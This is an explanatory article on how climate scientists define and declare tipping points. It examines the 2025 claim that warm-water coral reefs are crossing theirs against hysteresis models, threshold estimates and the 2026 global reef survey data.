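# Declaring climate tipping points crossed: coral reefs, ice sheets, and what a declaration about AI would need

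## What does it mean to say that a tipping point has been crossed?

In October 2025 the University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, written by 160 researchers, declared that warm-water coral reefs are crossing their tipping point at 1.4°C of global warming. It added that parts of the polar ice sheets may already have crossed theirs, which would commit the world to several metres of eventual sea-level rise.

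A climate tipping point is a threshold, usually a level of global warming, beyond which part of the Earth system keeps changing through its own feedbacks until it reaches a different state. In these feedbacks, a change causes more of the same change. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into lower, warmer air and melts faster. Other processes, such as snowfall in Greenland, hold the feedback in check until the tipping point is crossed. After that, the change continues even if the warming stops. Researchers call the parts of the Earth that can behave this way tipping systems or, in older papers, tipping elements. The usual list includes the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica, the Amazon rainforest, permafrost, warm-water coral reefs and the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the currents that carry warm water north through the Atlantic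 and return cold water at depth.

The idea of a climate tipping point is older than the term. Thomas Stocker, a climate scientist at the University of Bern, traces it to a 1961 conceptual model of the deep ocean in which the circulation could change state suddenly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, wrote of "surprises" and irreversibility in its first report, in 1990. Much of the present vocabulary comes from *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system* (Lenton, Held and colleagues, 2008). By 2025 so many definitions were in use that the IPCC and the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) held a workshop in Paris partly to sort them out. Stocker presented his history there, and the WCRP and IPCC published the proceedings as *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026).

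### What the definitions require

Most people hear two things in "tipping point": that the change will be sudden, and that it will be permanent. Neither follows from the definition that Lenton and his co-authors gave, which describes a critical threshold where a tiny disturbance can alter a system's state or development qualitatively. The formal version makes this plainer. Armstrong McKay and colleagues, who reviewed the known thresholds in 2022, restate it in their supplement, *Reassessment of climate tipping points*, roughly as follows:

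|F(ρ_crit + δρ, after time T) − F(ρ_crit, after time T)| ≥ F̂ > 0

Here ρ is the pressure, ρ_crit its critical value, δρ a small addition, and F the state of the system. For example, two identical ice sheets could be held at different levels of warming, one at ρ_crit and the other at ρ_crit + δρ. There is a tipping point at ρ_crit if, after a time T that suits the system, their states differ by at least F̂, an amount large enough to count as a difference in kind. For ice, T may be very long. The inequality does not specify how quickly the two ice sheets diverge within T, or whether the second would recover if the extra warming went away.

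The glossary of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, *Annex VII*, defines a tipping point as a threshold past which a system reorganises itself, "often abruptly and/or irreversibly". The word "often" means that tipping is usually abrupt or irreversible but doesn't have to be. *Key concepts*, from the 2023 edition of Exeter's Global Tipping Points report, requires that change become self-perpetuating beyond a threshold and have a substantial, widespread impact, but it expressly allows for tipping points that are slow or reversible.

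Some definitions are stricter. The glossary of IPBES, the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, includes a definition of *tipping point* from a 2019 IPCC report, under which the system does not return to its initial state even after the causes of the change ease. The definitions in IPBES's own assessments also require the change to be rapid.

The participants in the Paris workshop thought the Sixth Assessment wording was too vague and complained that different fields used it in conflicting ways. They also disliked the word "point", because some systems have several thresholds. They defined a tipping system instead, as any part of the Earth that, once past a critical threshold, changes in a way that feeds itself and is abrupt, "not reversible on human timescales", or both. This excludes slow changes that reverse easily, which the 2008 definition would include.

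| Definition | Must the change feed itself? | Must it be abrupt? | Must it be irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenton and colleagues, 2008 | Not stated | No | No |
| IPCC wording of 2019, in the IPBES glossary | Not stated | No ("often") | Yes |
| IPBES, own assessments | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| IPCC, Sixth Assessment | Not stated | No ("often") | No ("often") |
| Global Tipping Points, 2023 | Yes | No ("frequently") | No ("often") |
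| WCRP and IPCC workshop | Yes | Yes, unless irreversible | Yes, unless abrupt |

The workshop's wording is an improvement, but it relies on "irreversible" and "human timescales", which the participants noted still needed definitions. They also changed the definition of "abrupt". In the Sixth Assessment, a change is abrupt if it is substantially faster than the typical rate of change in the system's history. Under the proposed definition, a change is abrupt if the response speeds up out of proportion to whatever is driving it, so an ice sheet's retreat could take centuries and still count as abrupt.

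"Irreversible" needs the most care because people use it for two different situations. In one, the system stays in its new state even after the original conditions return. In the other, it recovers, but too slowly for anyone alive to benefit. The review *Extreme Events Contributing to Tipping Elements and Tipping Points* allows for both. The IPCC's glossary covers the slow case by defining a state as irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that. For example, it describes marine ice sheet instability as irreversible "on the decadal to centennial time scale". This instability is the self-sustaining retreat of a grounding line, where ice resting on the seabed begins to float, over a bed that deepens inland. A claim of irreversibility is close to untestable unless it specifies a period and the conditions under which the system would have to recover.

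### A model with two states

A single equation shows most of what these definitions are trying to capture:

dx/dt = x − x³ + p

The variable x is the condition of the system, and p is the pressure on it. The left-hand side is the rate at which x changes, so the system is at rest wherever the right-hand side equals zero.

With no pressure (p = 0), the system has three resting values, −1, 0 and 1. The outer two are stable, so the system returns to them after a small nudge. The value 0 is the dividing point between them. From just below 0 the system moves down to −1, and from just above 0 it moves up to 1. Here −1 represents the living reef or the intact ice sheet, and 1 represents whatever replaces it.

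As the pressure p slowly increases, the lower resting state rises and the watershed falls towards it. At p = 0.3 they are at about x = −0.79 and x = −0.34. At p = 0.385 they meet near x = −0.58 and both disappear. Mathematicians call this a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. Above that pressure only the upper resting state remains, and the system moves to it, at about x = 1.15.

Suppose someone then brings p back to 0.3. The lower state exists again, but the system stays in the upper state because it is on the wrong side of the watershed. Even at p = 0, it remains at 1. It drops back only when p falls below −0.385 and the upper state vanishes. Reversing the tip therefore requires p to fall from 0.385 to −0.385, twice the rise from zero that caused it.

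This is called hysteresis, which means that the pressure must fall well below the level that caused a change before the change reverses. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* makes a related point about climate tipping elements in general, that a return to pre-industrial conditions may not bring back what was lost. The gap between the two levels differs from system to system. It is symmetrical here because of the equation chosen, and the value 0.385 is not an estimate for reefs.

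The model also simplifies by having only one state variable and one threshold. The world's reefs differ in their corals and in their past exposure to heat, so a "tipping point of warm-water reefs" is a summary of many local thresholds. Similarly, the basins of an ice sheet may tip at different times.

### Why nobody may notice

The lower state has gone, yet the system may look much as it did. To see why, zoom in on the place where the two resting states met. Measure x from that spot, write r for the excess of pressure over the threshold (suitably scaled), and the equation reduces to

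dx/dt = r + x²

When r is positive, x always increases, but at x = 0 its speed is only r, which is close to zero just past the threshold. Adding up the time spent at every value of x gives a total passage time of π/√r, which is about 31 time units for r = 0.01 and about 16 for r = 0.04. Quadrupling r halves the passage time, and the passage takes very long when r is only slightly above zero.

The system also changes little during the wait. Half of the wait passes while x lies between −√r and √r. In the original equation, r = 0.01 corresponds to a pressure about 1.5 percent above the threshold. At that pressure, the system spends about 16 time units in this range and moves about 0.12, out of a total distance of 1.7. Far from the threshold, it would have recovered from most of a small disturbance within one time unit. An observer would see the system drift a little and then more or less settle,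 although there is no longer any nearby state in which it could settle.

Committed change is change that has not yet happened but will follow from present conditions. The researchers who presented the WCRP's assessment in Paris listed a long delay between irreversible commitment and the full response among the common traits of tipping systems. Ice sheets are the standard example. Ricarda Winkelmann, who worked on the assessment's ice chapter, told the workshop that warming in the coming decades could trigger sea-level rise that unfolds over much longer periods.

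The figure of 31 time units applies only under "present conditions", meaning that the pressure stays where it is. If the pressure falls again soon enough, the system is no longer committed to tipping.

### Going over and coming back

How long is "in time"? Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked it out for an overshoot, a temporary rise above the threshold followed by a return below it. Let the excess pressure climb to a peak R and fall again along a parabola, so that r = R − ct². The equation near the threshold becomes

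dx/dt = R − ct² + x²

On the border between escaping and returning, the system follows a straight line, x = √c · t. Put that line into the equation and the squared terms cancel, leaving √c = R. The pressure exceeds the threshold from t = −√(R/c) to t = √(R/c), which on the border makes a total of 2/√R. Calling that total time t_e, the system comes back as long as

R × t_e² < 4

A peak excess of 0.01 is therefore safe for up to 20 time units, and a peak excess of 0.04 for up to 10. For the safe time above the threshold to double, the peak excess must be a quarter as large. Ritchie and his co-authors write the general limit as d × R × t_e² ≤ 16, where d is the system's recovery rate squared, divided by its distance from the threshold, in the limit as that distance shrinks to zero. For the equation above, d equals 4, and the general limit gives the same result.

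Ritchie and colleagues tried the rule on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon. In summer the land heats up faster than the ocean, which draws in moist wind. The moisture falls as rain and releases heat, which warms the air over land further and strengthens the wind. If the region reflects too much sunlight, because of haze for example, this loop fails and the monsoon shuts down. In the model this happens when the reflected share of sunlight passes about 0.53, compared with roughly 0.47 today. The share could stay above the threshold for about 30 years without lasting harm if it peaked 0.005 above it, and for about 15 years if it peaked 0.02 above it. In one pair of runs, humidity dipped and recovered after an overshoot of 0.02 lasting 11 years, but collapsed after an overshoot of 0.03 lasting 13 years. They present these figures as illustrations of the rule and advise against using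 them for policy.

The rule holds for overshoots that are small, slow and roughly parabolic. For larger ones, the safe time shrinks faster than the rule predicts, according to *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024). A fourfold excess can cut it to nearly a quarter, where the rule would give a half. Random disturbances also make the boundary between safe and unsafe less sharp, because a run of them in the same direction can push x past the watershed while the pressure is still below the threshold.

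What these time units amount to in years depends on the system. Take the same small excess, r = 0.01. In a system whose natural time unit is one year, passage takes 31 years and the longest safe overshoot is 20. Where the unit is a century, passage takes about 3,100 years, and an overshoot could last 2,000 years and still end well. (Neither is an estimate for any real reef or ice sheet.)

Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021) applied this reasoning to four climate systems in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*. They calculated how far and for how long warming could overshoot before settling at 1.5°C without tipping these systems. They count Amazon dieback and the monsoon as fast because either could tip within decades. Joe Clarke told Mongabay (2021) that the nearest tipping points were fortunately believed to be slow, which "may give us a lifeline".

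Coral reefs respond to heat within a season, and the 2025 declaration places them first among the systems to tip. That speed leaves little room for a temporary overshoot, but the damage shows early, so a declaration can cite it as evidence. Ice sheets respond much more slowly. There may be centuries in which to bring the temperature back down, but for much of that time the ice might show no visible evidence that anyone needs to.

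### Five things that "crossed" can mean

A person who announces that a system has crossed its tipping point could be making any of five claims.

1. Warming exceeds the central estimate of the threshold.
2. Warming exceeds the whole threshold range, including the highest estimate.
3. Self-sustaining change has begun, so that the system would carry on towards another state if the pressure stayed at its present level.
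4. The loss is irreversible, meaning that the system would not recover within a stated time even if the pressure fell by a stated amount.
5. The new state has arrived.

The two claims about warming compare measured warming with an estimated threshold. Imagine a system whose threshold researchers put at 1.5°C, with a lowest estimate of 1.0°C and a highest of 2.0°C. At 1.4°C of warming, it has not passed the central estimate or the top of the range, but it may still have tipped because the true threshold could be 1.2°C. Armstrong McKay and colleagues call tipping "possible" once warming passes the lowest estimate and "likely" once it passes the central one. At 2.1°C, warming has passed every estimate, and the remaining doubt is mostly about whether the experts got the range right. Neither claim requires observing the system itself, so a new threshold estimate can change whether the system counts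 as having crossed, even if the system has not changed.

To show that self-sustaining change has begun, researchers have to show that a system would keep getting worse even if the pressure on it stopped growing. A decline in coral or ice is not enough, because any system gets worse under growing pressure. Since the pressure is still growing, the evidence has to come largely from models and from an understanding of the feedbacks.

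Whether the change is also irreversible depends on what people are able to do, as the two-state model shows. Suppose the pressure has passed the threshold and x has moved up to −0.1. If the pressure drops at once to zero, the watershed returns to 0, which puts the system on the safe side, and it slides back to −1. If the pressure drops only to 0.3, the watershed is at −0.34, which the system has already passed, so it carries on to its new state. A reef or glacier in a given condition can therefore be recoverable under some climate policies but not others. Calling something a "point of no return" always assumes some limit on how far and how fast the pressure could come down.

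The arrival of the new state is the easiest of the five to establish, but it usually comes too late to be useful. The Exeter paper argues for speaking early because anyone who waits for certainty that a system has crossed a tipping point will have waited too long to act.

The five need not come true in the order listed. Warming can exceed the whole range and come back before anything irreversible happens, as in a safe overshoot. A single extreme year can tip a system that was still below its threshold. Winkelmann told the Paris workshop that the speed of warming can also cause tipping, and that some basins beneath the East Antarctic ice may tip because the ice cannot keep pace, even at a level of warming it could have withstood had the warming come slowly. A system can also reach a new state that later proves reversible, at least under the looser definitions.

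Even the idea of reversal is hard to apply outside the model. Hysteresis describes how a system behaves when it is disturbed and then returned to its original conditions. The workshop participants pointed out that the real climate is unlikely to return to its earlier state, which makes "true irreversibility" hard to assess.

These claims are easily confused, as the wording of the October 2025 Exeter declaration shows. Its summary states that the polar ice sheets "are approaching tipping points", and in the same sentence that this commits the world to metres of irreversible sea-level rise. The next page states that parts of those ice sheets "may also have crossed" them. On the usual meaning of the words, an ice sheet still approaching its threshold has not yet committed the world to that rise, and neither sentence gives a period over which the rise would be irreversible. For reefs, the declaration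 uses "are crossing", which could mean that warming has entered the threshold range, that the dieback now sustains itself, or both.

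## Why did a 2025 report say that coral reefs are crossing their tipping point?

The University of Exeter researchers put the tipping point of warm-water reefs at 1.2°C of global warming, within a range of 1.0 to 1.5°C. They say reefs "are crossing" it because the world has warmed by 1.35 to 1.4°C and reefs have just suffered the most widespread bleaching on record. How much this proves depends on where the range came from, and on what a single tipping point can mean for reefs scattered around the world.

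### How heat can tip a reef

Algae live in the tissue of reef-building corals, feeding them and giving them their colour. In a marine heatwave the corals expel the algae and turn white, which biologists call bleaching. A bleached coral can recover if the water cools soon enough, but otherwise it starves.

Most corals recover from an occasional bout of bleaching, so bleaching alone isn't a tipping point. But according to the coral chapter of the Exeter report, most researchers think that reefs cannot keep up with more than about two severe heatwaves per decade, because corals need more time between them to breed, settle and grow back. Seaweed then takes over the space left by dead coral. It competes with the surviving corals and keeps young ones from settling, which leads to further coral loss. This shift happens more easily where people have caught the fish that graze on seaweed, or where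 sewage and fertiliser feed it. Once seaweed dominates, corals may struggle to return even if the warming stops or reverses.

All of this happens on one reef at a time. Seaweed that smothers a reef in Belize does not affect a reef in Fiji, but heat reaches many reefs at once. In their assessment table, the Exeter researchers express high confidence that reefs can tip locally and in regional clusters, but they give no rating for the world's reefs as one system. Their rating also covers only whether reefs can tip under plausible future conditions, not whether they already have. The 1.2°C figure is an estimate of the warming at which losses become widespread worldwide.

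### The argument for declaring it

McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025), who co-wrote the coral chapter, explained their reasoning in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* the day after the news broke. They argue that warming has passed the central estimate of the tipping point, that 2024 was above the 1.5°C at the top of the range, and that long-term warming will reach that level within a decade. They conclude that "yes", the tipping point has been breached, but in the same sentence they say more mildly that reefs are "already reaching a dangerous tipping point".

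These are all facts or forecasts about temperature. Warming has passed the central estimate, if one accepts that estimate. The hot year of 2024 is weaker evidence than it appears, because thresholds of this kind refer to long-term warming, which climate scientists average over about 30 years. Such an average already allows for some hotter years, so one year at 1.5°C doesn't take the world past the top of the range, though it can still do great harm to corals. A forecast of 1.5°C for the coming decade is a good reason to expect reefs to tip and to act now, but it can't show that they have started to tip.

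The evidence from the reefs themselves is the bleaching that began in January 2023. In April 2024, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the International Coral Reef Initiative declared it the fourth global bleaching event. By May 2025, heat strong enough to bleach corals had reached 83.8 percent of the world's reefs, compared with 65.7 percent in the event of 2014 to 2017. NOAA had to add three new levels to the top of its alert scale.

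These percentages measure exposure to heat, not how many corals bleached or died, although press reports tended to blur the difference. Scientific American's *Coral Die-Off Marks Earth's First Climate 'Tipping Point,' Scientists Say*, for example, describes the event as affecting more than 84 percent of coral ecosystems. When the Exeter researchers finished their text, the event was still under way and nobody had a global count of the dead coral. The most recent worldwide figure they could cite was a loss of about 14 percent between 2009 and 2018.

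### Why not in 2023?

Warming had already passed 1.2°C when Exeter published its first Global Tipping Points report in 2023, but that report didn't declare that coral reefs were crossing their tipping point. McField and colleagues say this was because they weren't yet sure warming would come so close to 1.5°C so soon. The heat of 2024 and the worst bleaching on record followed. They add that in 2023 there was less awareness of how severe the overshoot of 1.5°C would be without much stronger cuts in emissions.

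Michael Studivan, a coral ecologist at the University of Miami, told Scientific American that the period of recovery that used to follow each disturbance "is not really happening any more". If surveys confirm this, it is better evidence of tipping than any global temperature, because the seaweed feedback would stop reefs from recovering.

The researchers' answer also shows that they required more than warming above the central estimate, or they would have made the declaration in 2023. They used a more cautious standard, waiting until warming was near the top of the range and the damage was plain to see. But in the University of Exeter report's chapter on overshoot, the researchers use the central estimate alone. They note that current warming exceeds it and conclude that "therefore tipping is likely underway".

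### Where the 1.2°C came from

In their 2022 review, Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the threshold for reefs at 1.5°C, with a range of 1.0 to 2.0°C. The 2023 Exeter report lowered the central estimate to 1.2°C and the top of the range to 1.5°C. The 2025 edition kept both figures.

At 1.4°C of warming, the revision alone changes tipping from "possible" to "likely" in the vocabulary of the 2022 review, because 1.4°C is below the old central estimate but above the new one.

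The University of Exeter report gives two reasons to prefer the lower figure. First, observers already see widespread coral death at about 1.4°C, which fits poorly with a central estimate of 1.5°C. Second, heat seldom acts alone. Overfishing, pollution, disease and acidifying water also weaken corals, so a reef under several pressures will tip at a lower temperature than it would from warming alone. Pearce-Kelly and colleagues reviewed these combined pressures in a 2025 paper and found 1.2°C, with the same range, to be appropriate. They also proposed a long-term limit of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide, which the atmosphere has already exceeded, and warned that a full study of how the pressures interact would probably lower the threshold further. Pearce-Kelly is also the first author of the report's coral chapter, so his paper is not an independent check on it.

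If local pressures help set the threshold, "thermal tipping point" is a slightly misleading name for it. A government could raise the temperature its reefs can withstand by stopping overfishing and treating its sewage, as the Exeter researchers recommend.

The 1.2°C figure comes from expert judgement, not from a formula applied to bleaching records. For the 2023 edition, more than 120 scientists read the literature on each system and reached what they call "collective expert judgement", and the 2025 edition updates that work. The 2025 team also considered contrary evidence. One review had found that researchers disproportionately cite the methods that predict the heaviest coral losses. Laboratory work had suggested that many Indo-Pacific corals could inherit enough heat tolerance to cope with warming in line with the Paris Agreement. The team kept its range, mainly because the laboratory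 studies left out other pressures on corals and nobody had confirmed their results on real reefs.

Expert judgement may well be the best method available for a question like this, but the ends of the range have no clear statistical meaning. The upper end, 1.5°C, could be the highest value that anyone considered possible or only the highest that seemed reasonable, and the report's most striking number depends on which it is.

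### The "over 99 percent" probability

The Exeter researchers estimate a more than 99 percent chance, or "virtually certain", that reefs will tip if warming stops at 1.5°C and stays there. Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies*, the web version of the chapters, repeats this figure among the key messages on corals.

The 99 percent figure comes from a Monte Carlo analysis, which represents an uncertain quantity with many random draws. For each system, the computer repeatedly draws a threshold from the estimated range and checks whether the warming exceeds it. The share of draws in which the system tips is its probability of tipping. For reefs the range ends at 1.5°C, so at 1.5°C of warming they tip in practically every draw. The researchers acknowledge that the upper end of the range explains this result. The figure therefore reflects the assumption that the threshold cannot lie above 1.5°C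 and adds no new evidence about reefs.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the range. Suppose that the probability of each possible threshold rises in a straight line from zero at the lowest estimate, a, to a peak at the central estimate, c, and then falls in a straight line to zero at the highest, b. Statisticians call this a triangular distribution. The chance P that the true threshold lies below a given warming w is then

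P = (w − a)² / [(b − a)(c − a)] when w is between a and c

P = 1 − (b − w)² / [(b − a)(b − c)] when w is between c and b

For the 2025 range at 1.4°C, this gives 1 − 0.1²/(0.5 × 0.3), or 93 percent. For the 2022 range, it gives 0.4²/(1.0 × 0.5), or 32 percent. The last column of the table keeps the 2025 estimates but raises the top of the range by 0.2°C.

| Warming | 2025 range (1.0, 1.2, 1.5°C) | 2022 range (1.0, 1.5, 2.0°C) | 2025 range with its top at 1.7°C |
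|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2°C | 40% | 8% | 29% |
| 1.3°C | 73% | 18% | 54% |
| 1.4°C | 93% | 32% | 74% |
| 1.5°C | 100% | 50% | 89% |

These numbers are illustrations, not anyone's estimates for real reefs. The triangular shape is an assumption, and another shape would change most of the numbers, but not the 100 percent, because any distribution that ends at 1.5°C gives 100 percent there. On the IPCC's likelihood scale, which the Exeter researchers also use, 93 percent is "very likely" and 32 percent is "unlikely". So two ranges that experts published a year apart lead to opposite descriptions of the same moment.

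Exeter's figure of more than 99 percent is easy to confuse with one from the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming. That report projected that more than 99 percent of coral reefs would be lost at 2°C, and 70 to 90 percent at 1.5°C. Those are shares of the world's coral, whereas Exeter's figure is a probability. Both could be right, since reefs as a whole could be almost certain to tip at 1.5°C even if a tenth or more of the coral survives. The coral chapter cites 70 to 90 percent as the most widely supported projection, alongside two finer-scale studies that put the loss at 95 percent or more.

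### How strong a claim was it?

The answer varies between pages of the report, and more so when press coverage is included. *World's coral reefs crossing survival limit* (Perry, 2025) reported that Tim Lenton, who led the report, told the news agency AFP that "we're now almost certain that we crossed" the tipping point for tropical reefs. Perry's opening line says that reefs are almost certainly past "a point of no return". Science Media Centre Spain used the same phrase in its headline, *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025).

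| Wording | Where | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| The central estimate "has been crossed" | University of Exeter, key messages | Warming exceeds the central estimate |
| Reefs "are crossing" their tipping point | University of Exeter, summary | Either warming is inside the range or self-sustaining change has begun |
| Tipping is "likely underway" | University of Exeter, overshoot chapter | Self-sustaining change has probably begun |
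| Reefs "have crossed a dangerous tipping point" | University of Exeter, heading in the coral chapter | Self-sustaining change has begun |
| Reefs "might be in the reorganization phase in 2030" | University of Exeter, governance chapter | Self-sustaining change may have begun by 2030 |
| "almost certain that we crossed" | Lenton, in Perry | Self-sustaining change has almost certainly begun |
| "point of no return" | Perry; Science Media Centre Spain | The loss is irreversible |

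The best-supported wording is the most modest one, that warming has passed the central estimate of the reefs' tipping point. The text under the heading that reefs "have crossed" a tipping point opens with the same temperature comparison. The governance chapter, unlike the rest of the report, implies that reefs may not have crossed in 2025. In its scheme, a system enters "reorganization" once it has crossed, and reefs only might be at that stage in 2030. This inconsistency concerns the report's main finding, although some inconsistency is to be expected with so many contributors.

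Lenton's "almost certain" is stronger than the "likely" in the overshoot chapter. It is close to the 93 percent in the illustration above, so someone could defend it using the 2025 range, but not the 2022 range.

None of these statements means that long-term warming has passed the whole range, or that the world's reefs have reached their new state. The coral chapter does cite reports that reefs in parts of the Caribbean have already shifted away from coral to a new state.

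The phrase "point of no return" has the weakest support. Lenton does not use it in the remarks that Perry quotes. Below its headline, Science Media Centre Spain says that reefs will be lost "unless global warming is reversed", which means the loss could still be prevented. McField and colleagues state, "We're not saying everything is now lost." Pep Canadell, who directs the Global Carbon Project, a research group that tracks greenhouse gases, preferred to set aside "the controversy over what is and is not a tipping point". He considered the harm to reefs and to the people who fish them clear regardless.

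### What cooling would save

McField and her co-authors expect working reefs to survive only in a few isolated refuges unless warming falls below 1.2°C, after as short an overshoot as possible, and eventually to about 1°C. Holding warming at 1.5°C, the more ambitious goal of the Paris Agreement, would not be enough. Even reefs that persist would probably have fewer coral species and a simpler structure. The researchers say that their job was to work out what reefs need, whether or not it is feasible, but they believe it is feasible with deep cuts in emissions and large-scale removal of carbon dioxide, mainly by restoring natural ecosystems. Current policies lead to about 2.7°C of warming later this century.

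This advice is hard to reconcile with the chapter on overshoot, where the University of Exeter researchers list reefs among the systems most likely to tip even during a brief overshoot. Their goal is to bring warming below 1.5°C before 2100 and below 1°C only on longer timescales, so the world would spend most of a century above 1.2°C. A single fast system with a threshold of 1.2°C would tip long before the temperature came back down. Because of hysteresis, cooling to just under 1.2°C would then do little to revive it.

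The advice makes more sense if reefs have many thresholds. Some reefs tipped before the world reached 1.2°C, and others still have not tipped at 1.4°C. Cooling would protect the surviving reefs, and their larvae might in time reseed some of the others. On this view, 1°C is the level at which few reefs are in danger, and the advice does not require evidence that a collapsed reef would recover at that temperature. "Are crossing" then fairly describes thousands of reefs that tip at different times, and there may never be a single date on which the world's reefs crossed. "Point of no return" could be accurate for a particular reef that has turned to seaweed and rubble, but for reefs as a whole it contradicts the advice on how to save them.

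## Do reef surveys and models bear the coral claim out?

Reef surveys and models only partly support the coral claim. Surveys show that heatwaves are killing coral faster than it grows back, but they also recorded regrowth as recently as 2019, so they don't show that recovery has failed worldwide. Models in which corals evolve predict severe losses this century, followed by a recovery that takes hundreds of years. Neither clearly shows a single moment at which the world's reefs tipped.

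### From hot water to dead coral

Reef scientists measure heat stress in degree heating weeks, which combine how hot a heatwave is with how long it lasts. In *Global coral reef collapse is not inevitable*, the Oxford earth scientist Noam Vogt-Vincent gives the example of a reef where the warmest month usually averages 28°C. If the water stays at 29°C for four weeks, the reef accumulates (29 − 28) × 4 = 4 degree heating weeks. Two weeks at 30°C would give the same total.

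NOAA treats four degree heating weeks as enough to cause bleaching and eight as enough to kill corals, but these thresholds are rough. *Considerations for determining warm-water coral reef tipping points* (Pearce-Kelly, Altieri and colleagues, 2025) puts mass bleaching at 8 to 12 degree heating weeks, but also quotes an IPCC finding that four to six weeks at 1°C above the summer maximum is enough to cause it.

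A bleached coral may die within weeks or a few months, regain its algae, or survive with slower growth and fewer offspring. *See How Much Corals Have Declined in Just 40 Years* (Hobson, 2026) includes photographs of Florida Keys corals that were golden in 2021 and white by 2023. The second photograph shows bleaching, but only a later visit could show how many of the corals survived.

The same caution applies to the global bleaching event of early 2023 to mid-2025, whose headline figure of 84 percent refers to heat exposure. Observers documented mass bleaching in at least 83 countries and territories, according to ECO Magazine's *World’s Fourth Mass Coral Bleaching Event Likely Ended in 2025*. Down To Earth's *Coral bleaching events becoming more frequent leaving reefs little time to recover* reported that in 2024 alone, more than 40 percent of reefs had enough heat to risk both bleaching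 and death.

Deciding when the global bleaching event had ended also took judgement. Derek Manzello, who coordinates NOAA's Coral Reef Watch, told ECO Magazine that his team waited until the southern summer of 2025–26 had passed without widespread bleaching before declaring the event over. He expects reefs to bleach almost every year from now on, which will make it harder to tell when one global event ends and the next begins.

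### What the surveys found

Researchers need people in the water to find out how much coral died. The Global Coral Reef Monitoring Network (GCRMN) pools surveys from about 600 partners in more than 120 countries and territories. It published its seventh assessment, *Status of Coral Reefs of the World* (2026), on 31 August 2026, ten months after the Exeter declaration. The assessment draws on 87,299 surveys of 36,886 sites between 1980 and 2024.

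Because surveyors visit some regions far more often than others, GCRMN used Bayesian hierarchical models, which fill gaps in sparse data with information from better-surveyed reefs. It then weighted each region by its reef area. The assessment was the network's first to go through outside peer review. GCRMN has published its code but cannot share the raw surveys, which belong to its partners, so outsiders can check the method but not rerun the whole analysis.

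Coral cover, the share of a reef's surface occupied by living hard coral, averaged 30.2 percent in 1980–2009 and 27.3 percent in 2020–2024, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. The widely reported decline of 9.5 percent is the same drop relative to the earlier average, with a 95 percent credible interval of 4.0 to 14.5 percent.

The five-year average also hides the latest loss, a relative fall of 8.9 percent in coral cover between 2023 and 2024, the largest one-year drop on record. Cover reached 25.8 percent, about 15 percent below the 1980–2009 average. The surveys stop in 2024, but severe bleaching continued in Western Australia in early 2025, so they do not capture the event's full toll.

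The baseline makes the decline look smaller too. Early data are scarce, and many reefs were almost certainly damaged before anyone surveyed them. Vogt-Vincent puts coral cover in the late twentieth century at half its historical level. On that estimate, the 9.5 percent describes further losses from reefs that were already badly depleted. (It isn't comparable with the 14 percent loss between 2009 and 2018 that the Exeter researchers cited, which starts from a different baseline.)

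Coral cover has fallen in steps. The four global bleaching events since 1998 coincided with relative losses of 6.5, 9.9, 6.6 and 8.9 percent. GCRMN (2026) also reports that bleaching-level heat reached 37 percent of reefs in the 2010 event, 68 percent in 2014–2017 and 84 percent in 2023–2025. Exposure is a poor guide to how much coral has died, since it more than doubled between 2010 and the latest event while the measured loss was no larger. Surviving corals may have become more tolerant, or earlier heatwaves may already have killed the most sensitive ones. The incomplete count for the latest event may also explain part of the discrepancy.

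### Less time to recover, or less ability?

After the third event, coral cover grew by about 6 percent between 2017 and 2019, with a credible interval of 2.1 to 10.0 percent. The event had reduced cover by 6.6 percent, so on the central estimates, reefs returned to about 99 percent of their pre-event cover within two years (0.934 × 1.06 = 0.99). They had not recovered the losses of 2010, and cover has not returned to its 1980–2009 average at any point since 2010. The drop in 2023–24 was larger than the 2017–2019 gain.

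GCRMN's researchers attribute the long decline mainly to more frequent major disturbances. These used to strike about once a decade, but in many regions they now come every four to six years. In their simulations, coral cover keeps declining whenever disturbances come more often than once in ten years.

Frequent heatwaves can lower coral cover in two ways, and only one of them involves a tipping point. Reefs may regrow as well as ever but have less time to do it, or they may lose the ability to regrow. A simple calculation shows what the first looks like. Suppose each heatwave kills a share L of the coral, and between heatwaves the reef regains a share f of whatever is missing from its full cover, K. The cover just before each heatwave then settles at

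C = fK / [1 − (1 − f)(1 − L)]

If each heatwave kills 9 percent of the coral and ten quiet years replace 80 percent of what is missing, cover settles at 98 percent of K with a heatwave every ten years, 93 percent with one every five years, and 66 percent with one every year. These values are illustrative, and real heatwaves are also getting hotter. Yearly heatwaves leave the reef with much less coral, but there is no threshold, and the coral returns if heatwaves become rarer. For the reef to tip, f itself has to shrink as coral disappears, as it would if the seaweed feedback took hold.

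Seaweed cover is therefore a useful check. GCRMN found that it had risen by 44 percent in relative terms since the reference period, but only to 6.8 percent of the reef surface in 2024, and sees no global shift towards algae. In the Caribbean, however, seaweed dominance is well documented. Down To Earth's *Caribbean coral reefs have halved since 1980s as heat, disease intensify* reports an 85 percent surge in seaweed after the region lost many of its grazing sea urchins. A fast-spreading coral disease has also reached 30 countries. The feedback behind the tipping claim does seem to operate in the Caribbean, but disease and the loss of urchins did much to start it, along with heat.

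GCRMN's researchers conclude, "Coral reefs have not crossed a point of no return." The rebound of 2017–2019 supports them because it shows that reefs could still regrow. But it doesn't rule out committed change, and the researchers' own simulations project continued decline if heatwaves stay as frequent as they are now. The assessment's data are therefore consistent with the view that reefs are heading for a different state unless the pressure eases.

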